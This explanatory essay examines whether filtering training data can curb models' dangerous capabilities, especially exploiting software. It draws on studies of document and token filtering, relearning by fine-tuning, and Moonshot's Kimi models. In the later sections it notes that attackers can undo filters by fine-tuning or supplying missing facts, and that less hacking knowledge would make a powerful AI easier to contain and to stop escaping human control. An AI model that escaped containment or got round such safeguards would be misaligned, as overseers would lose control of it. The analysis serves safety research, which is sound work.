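Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2025 and found a smaller effect. Filtering lowered a model's score on a test of harmful capabilities from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The model did not get significantly worse at general knowledge, prose or code.

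### Supplying the missing information in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was hard for a non-expert to answer alone but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so filtering had removed the knowledge but left the ability to read and apply it.

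Circuit breaking did better than filtering when models were given the abstract, often preventing them from answering. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

In 2025 the researchers played down this weakness in a footnote. They argued that an attacker with a search tool that can find the missing facts could read the results directly and would gain little from the model. O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, has since withdrawn that argument and writes that he was thinking of the chatbots of summer 2025. He already knows how to code, yet a group of Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock help him a great deal. He now thinks that the paper was too optimistic and that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe.

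His example applies more directly to hacking than to biology. An agent attacking Fernpack can read the source, run the program and look up its past flaws without a human expert, whereas a biologist who gets the right facts from a model still has to do the laboratory work.

### Removing medical text token by token

Deleting whole documents discards harmless text and misses short dangerous passages in documents on other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject. A classifier marked the medical tokens in a web corpus. In one version, those tokens stayed in the input but the model was not trained to predict them. In another, a blank marker replaced them.

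The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured how well each predicted medical text. They expressed the damage as

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

With tokens replaced in their training data, the largest models predicted medical text only as well as unfiltered models trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation, a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. Removing documents gave a slowdown of about 30 times. Relearning medicine would not necessarily take 7,000 times as much work.

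A 7,000-fold slowdown also looks more dramatic than the underlying change in prediction error, because error falls slowly as computation rises. If error were proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05 (an invented but plausible exponent), a 7,000-fold slowdown would make error 7,000^0.05 ≈ 1.56 times as high, and a 30-fold slowdown would make it about 1.19 times as high.

The loss of medical skill was still large. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and a judge model rated their answers to common health questions correct between a tenth and a twentieth as often as the unfiltered model's. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and about as well in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging for developers whose models are hundreds of times bigger than those tested. But Rathi and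 Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples that filtering misses.

### How fast a filtered model catches up

Rathi and Radford tested relearning separately, by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did. Among 1.8-billion-weight models, one trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as one that had gone through unlearning. One trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many, so document filtering was not much harder to undo than unlearning.

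Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the comparison and added their own method, which regularly interrupts training on the filtered corpus to push the model away from predicting a sample of the deleted medical documents. The table shows how many million tokens of fine-tuning each model needed to match an unfiltered one.

| Method | Model with 113 million weights | Model with 1.03 billion weights |
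|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Removing tokens | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Removing documents, with active suppression | 0.39 | 2.09 |

Active suppression made the larger model about 20 times harder to retrain than document filtering alone, but it somewhat weakened the model's biology. Retraining still took very little data in either case. The larger models trained on roughly 20 billion tokens, and after document filtering alone, 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about 0.0005% as much, made up for the deleted documents on this measure. With suppression, it took 0.01% as much.

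This seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where 300 million tokens were not enough, probably because the researchers measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and common terms, which takes little training text, but it needs particular facts to answer questions correctly. Neither measure comes close to testing whether a model can break into a program, which is the real concern with hacking.

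### Knowledge, tendencies and skills

Filtering has a worse record against toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which removing toxic or generally harmful text sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suggest that filtering works on knowledge because precise facts come from a few documents. They suggest it fails on tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which a model can display without any specific knowledge.

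Exploit skill draws on both specific facts and general habits. A filter could remove a precise fact, such as the location of Fernpack's 2021 flaw. But the habit of checking whether a copied length fits its space comes from a huge amount of ordinary code and debugging. If the variant argument is right and most new flaws repeat old mistakes, much of what makes a model dangerous is spread through material that no developer wants to delete.

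Rathi and Radford also note that their classifier detects text about a subject, whereas the developer wants to remove whatever text improves the dangerous skill. Some influential passages may not look relevant to the subject. This is probably common in security, because programmers often fix flaws without mentioning security. A filter based on security terms would leave those fixes in the corpus.

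When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter filtering threshold compensated for the errors but made the model worse at everything else. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that concentrates what the model learns about an unwanted subject in a designated set of weights, which the developer can later remove. In a test on Wikipedia's biology articles, this method was more robust to labelling errors than filtering, because unlabelled biology text still mostly updated the designated weights.

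### Leaving out a named program

Suppose Fernpack's maintainers ask AI developers to leave its source code out of their training data, to take away the "head start" that Dozono and colleagues describe.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether removing code from training data makes a model worse at exploiting it. The study used Lisp, an uncommon programming language, as a stand-in for a niche or proprietary codebase. The main models had 800 million weights and trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, scientific papers and code in other languages. The study compared models that also trained on about 40 million tokens of Lisp with models that did not. In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, removing material made models worse at predicting it, and this effect grew with model size. The effect on predicting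 everything else stayed small. The study measured only prediction, so it does not show whether a model would be worse at finding flaws in the removed code.

Chen and colleagues' experiments with disguised projects give a better idea of what an attacker would lose. The disguise made agents read much more but lowered their success only modestly. Removing Fernpack from the corpus might similarly make an attack slower and more expensive without preventing it.

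Removing Fernpack thoroughly would also be difficult, because other projects contain copies of it. The developer would have to find those copies, including modified ones, and the tutorials that quote the code.

Filtering Fernpack out of the training data would mostly hurt the people who use it. Models write valid calls far less often for library functions that are rare in public code, so programmers would get worse help with Fernpack, and so would the maintainers when they asked a model to review a patch. An attacker could still download the source and give it to the agent. An attacker may be unable to get the source of a private program, but that code is already missing from the corpus unless someone has leaked it.

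### Leaving out records of flaws

CVE entries would be much easier to remove because they are short and have a standard format, and a developer could delete them all without noticeably shrinking the corpus. There is some evidence that the information in them matters, since Fang and colleagues' GPT-4 agent exploited far more known flaws with their CVE descriptions than without them.

That experiment also shows why removing the descriptions from training data would achieve little, since the agent was given them in the prompt. An agent with internet access can look flaws up in the public catalogue, and one working offline could use a saved copy. Some models now accept a million tokens at once, enough for about 6,500 CVE entries of average length. O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness of filtering with biology abstracts, and it is worse here because one short entry often contains everything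 the agent was missing.

Testing a model on flaws disclosed after its training cutoff is a natural experiment in removing records of those flaws from its training data. Neither CyberGym nor the smart-contract study found that models did clearly worse on these flaws than on ones disclosed earlier.

A model can also practise on real flaws without the public record. *CyberForge* (2026) describes a system that plants flaws in real C and C++ projects, then runs each program to confirm that the flaw works and that the project still passes its own tests. The system produced 1,034 confirmed flaws in 80 projects. Models trained on recorded attempts at tasks based on these flaws improved by 3.3 to 14.7 percentage points on SEC-bench, a security benchmark. They also improved at repairing flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python, though the training code contained none of those languages.

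A shortage of good fine-tuning data is less likely to hold attackers back in security than in biology, where experts have to write or check the material. A computer can create a software flaw and confirm that it is real, so security material is likely to become cheaper to produce as models improve.

Data filtering would make models less useful to defenders, though perhaps not by much. Security teams use models to match known flaws to the software they run and to decide what to patch first. A model trained without CVE entries could still do this by consulting the CVE catalogue. It might also make fewer mistakes, since Al Haddad and colleagues suspected that outdated reports had misled the models they tested. Removing patches and bug discussions would do more harm, because models also learn how to repair code from them.

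### Leaving out security writing

Textbooks, tutorials and accounts of past attacks are the material most like the biology text that O'Brien and colleagues removed. If models learn the standard kinds of software mistake and ways to exploit them from this material, removing it could weaken their attacks on every program, including private ones.

The amount of security text is manageable, but deciding which of it to remove is harder. Suryanto and colleagues found a broad pool of about 125 million candidate security documents, which made up only 0.6% of the tokens in their web corpus. They kept about 13 million documents for their own training after mixing in general text, removing duplicates and selecting more strictly. A developer filtering for safety would have to decide what to do with the original pool, which is roughly ten times as large and presumably includes a lot of news, product pages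 and advice about passwords.

The standard test of hazardous security knowledge also includes harmless questions. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that human reviewers examined 128 questions from WMDP's cybersecurity section and judged 20 of them harmless. One was about which command changes a file's permissions, which any system administrator needs to know. A filter that reduced a model's score on this test to the level of guessing would have removed some ordinary computing knowledge too.

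Evidence on the benefits of filtering is limited and indirect. *MiST* reports the reverse experiment, in which an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on extra security text before the usual instruction training. Its average score on a group of cybersecurity tests rose from 57.6 to 62.4. The tests included multiple-choice questions, and a higher score on those is weak evidence that a model is better at exploiting software. The base model had also presumably been trained on a good deal of security text already, so removing all of it might have a larger effect than adding more.

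Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity material as well as Lisp, but the cybersecurity material was only about 40 million tokens of scientific papers, less than 0.05% of the pool that Suryanto and colleagues identified. The corpus still contained web text and code. They again measured prediction rather than hacking.

Another of their experiments suggests that related text can make up for much of what filtering removes. They trained small models on children's stories and left out certain themes. One filtered model had never seen a story in the category "A Deadline or Time Limit", yet it predicted such stories as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 65% of its training. Stories about deadlines share most of their vocabulary and structure with other stories. Security writing likewise overlaps with writing about programming, networks and operating systems, so a model trained without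 it would probably still learn much of its content.

Removing security writing could also lead models to write less secure code. Programmers often learn from tutorials about attacks that they should check the length of data before copying it. Old copies of faulty code would stay in the corpus because nothing marks them as faulty. The model would be trained on the mistakes without the explanations, and might repeat them in the code it writes for ordinary users. No one appears to have tested this, but a developer should do so before filtering at scale.

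An agent could recover some of this material at run time, since it can read a tutorial as easily as a CVE entry if it can identify the right tutorial. Judgement built up from thousands of examples is harder to fit into a prompt, and a model that has not encountered a type of attack in training may not look it up. Of the material a developer could realistically remove, filtering this material therefore has the best chance of a lasting effect on an agent. An attacker who can fine-tune the model could still train it on much of the missing material.

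### Leaving out programming

Removing all code from the training data would almost certainly prevent a model from exploiting software. An agent cannot find an unchecked length in C if it cannot read C, and a prompt cannot teach it programming from nothing. When Sharma and colleagues asked agents to work in languages with almost no public code, even the strongest depended heavily on Python.

One commenter on O'Brien's post wished that developers would filter all programming and hacking material out of training data, to make it harder for a dangerous AI to escape human control, but saw no realistic way to get them to do it. Coding is one of the main reasons companies buy these models. Such filtering would also hurt defenders, because a model that cannot program cannot repair software flaws.

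Narrow models are an exception. At a parliamentary hearing in October 2026, quoted in the same discussion, the British MP Sarah Edwards asked why developers need to train models "on everything in the world". She suggested that models for specific public-sector tasks would be easier to contain. A model that answers questions about parking permits does not need to be trained on C, and whoever commissions it could leave code out with little loss of usefulness. That would protect against misuse of that model, but attackers would use a different one.

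O'Brien is interested in the compromise of removing offensive security knowledge while keeping the rest of software engineering. He thinks this may be difficult, but says he once thought the same about biology. Harmful and benign knowledge may overlap more in security than in biology, though. If Mythos Preview really had no deliberate cyber training, a model can become a strong attacker largely by becoming a strong programmer, at least when it has also read about security.

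### Moonshot's test on exploits

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published the most direct evidence on removing cyber material from a capable model. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training corpus and reinforcement-learning tasks, while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights and said it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" by doing so.

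On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the removals scored 90.5%. If these scores are success rates, the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%, a real reduction in capability. But an attacker can usually try more than once. If attempts were independent, the chance of succeeding at least once in two tries would be 1 − 0.19² ≈ 96%, higher than the other version's 90.5% in one try. In practice, the model would fail on some targets every time, so a second try would help less.

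The comparison is limited evidence about filtering for two reasons. First, Moonshot removed reading material and practice together, so the drop may have come mostly from the missing practice, as people who think practice matters most for exploits would expect. Second, Maier (2026) concludes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the base had already learned from whatever security material was in the original corpus. Removing that material before pretraining might have had a larger effect, but would have cost far more.

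K3.1 Pro still did better on the test than its predecessor, so the data filtering set back Moonshot's progress in hacking by less than one release. This is consistent with the large gains from one Anthropic model to the next.

The original Kimi K3 was already weak at exploits for such a strong model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured a score of 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 did not take full control on any of the 41 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation, connecting the result to a White House adviser's allegation that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Fable has strict safeguards against cyber misuse, so its outputs would contain few exploits. If the allegation is true, K3's training data was accidentally filtered, and K3 learned programming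 from Fable but little about hacking. That would be evidence that the two skills can be separated to some extent, though K3 may have been weak at exploits for other reasons.

### What supporters of filtering reply

Researchers usually argue that filtering makes misuse harder and that delaying misuse is useful, but few claim that filtering would stop a determined attacker. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated open models to be four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. During that time, defenders can use the stronger models to find and repair flaws, and any further delay gives them longer to do so.

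The strength of this argument depends on how long the delay lasts, and it is hard to be optimistic in the case of hacking. The institute's estimate was six to ten months at the start of 2025, so the gap has been shrinking. The institute also warns that open models' growing cyber skills create a "persistent and irreversible" risk of misuse. Developers cannot recall published weights, and attackers can keep fine-tuning them indefinitely. Delay is most useful against people with little skill or money, who may use a model without modifying it.

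Supporters also recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. Rathi and Radford found that token removal made a model easier to train to refuse. After refusal training on health questions, the token-filtered model refused new health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. They add that a model with gaps in its knowledge has to reason more about a dangerous task before answering, which gives monitoring software more to detect. Monitoring helps only when the developer runs the model, because someone who downloads the weights can run it without the monitor.

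For closed models, filtering could let a company offer different levels of access. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered version for the public and a complete one for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a database of the missing material, which would make use of the weakness they found. Roland and colleagues trained one model with a removable module for each sensitive subject, so a company could switch on the cybersecurity module for a verified defender. The model performed nearly as well as five separately filtered models and took a fifth of the compute to train.

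These arrangements would reduce the harm to defenders, but defenders are hard to identify. The maintainers of a small library may have no company behind them and no way to prove who they are. Part of Moonshot's argument for open weights is that they help more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Reducing a model's hacking skills would make it less useful for that work, because attackers and defenders both start by finding flaws.

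O'Brien gives another reason to filter, which doesn't involve human attackers. Many proposals for controlling powerful AI systems rely on computer security, so a model that knows less about hacking would be easier to contain. Nobody would be fine-tuning the model to restore the missing knowledge here, which removes one of the main objections to filtering. But the model could still learn from what it reads while working, and a coding agent has to read a lot.

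### The censorship objection

Tools that remove one subject from training data can remove any other. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that researchers working on AI safety are unintentionally building tools for censors, and that pretraining filters have the deepest effect of these tools. When a model refuses to answer, users know that something is being withheld, but a model that never learned about an event cannot mention it unless someone supplies the information.

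Ball and Hackemann's evidence comes mainly from China. They cite press reports that Chinese developers filter out politically "problematic" material and build lists of banned keywords, much as O'Brien and colleagues built a list of biology terms. The Communist Party's official newspaper has produced a corpus of approved text for training models. Censorship can also reach a model without its developer's knowledge. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models avoided sensitive topics when users wrote in simplified Chinese, because government control had shaped the Chinese text available for training.

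They do not want safety research to stop, and they acknowledge that filtering is among the hardest of these methods to misuse because it requires access to the whole training process, a lot of computing power and considerable expertise. But governments and large companies have all three, and keyword filters are simple enough that the Chinese developers did not need safety researchers to invent them. The objection is stronger against newer work that makes filtering cheaper and more precise. A token-level filter could delete a name from thousands of documents and leave the surrounding text intact.

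A software company could ask for reports about flaws in its products to be removed from training data, arguing that they help attackers. Removing them would also hide a poor security record from customers who ask a model which product to buy. A government could make the same request about software it uses to monitor its citizens.

Ball and Hackemann call for competition among many models and for better auditing, so that outsiders can verify what developers have done to a model. Auditing a filter would ideally mean examining the deleted text, but publishing that text would give attackers a ready-made fine-tuning dataset. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their deleted text as a precaution. A developer could instead publish the filter's rules and the amount it removed, or let an independent body inspect the deleted documents in private. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies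 mentioned filtering harmful material, but none gave precise details of what or how much they had removed, or how they had checked the result.
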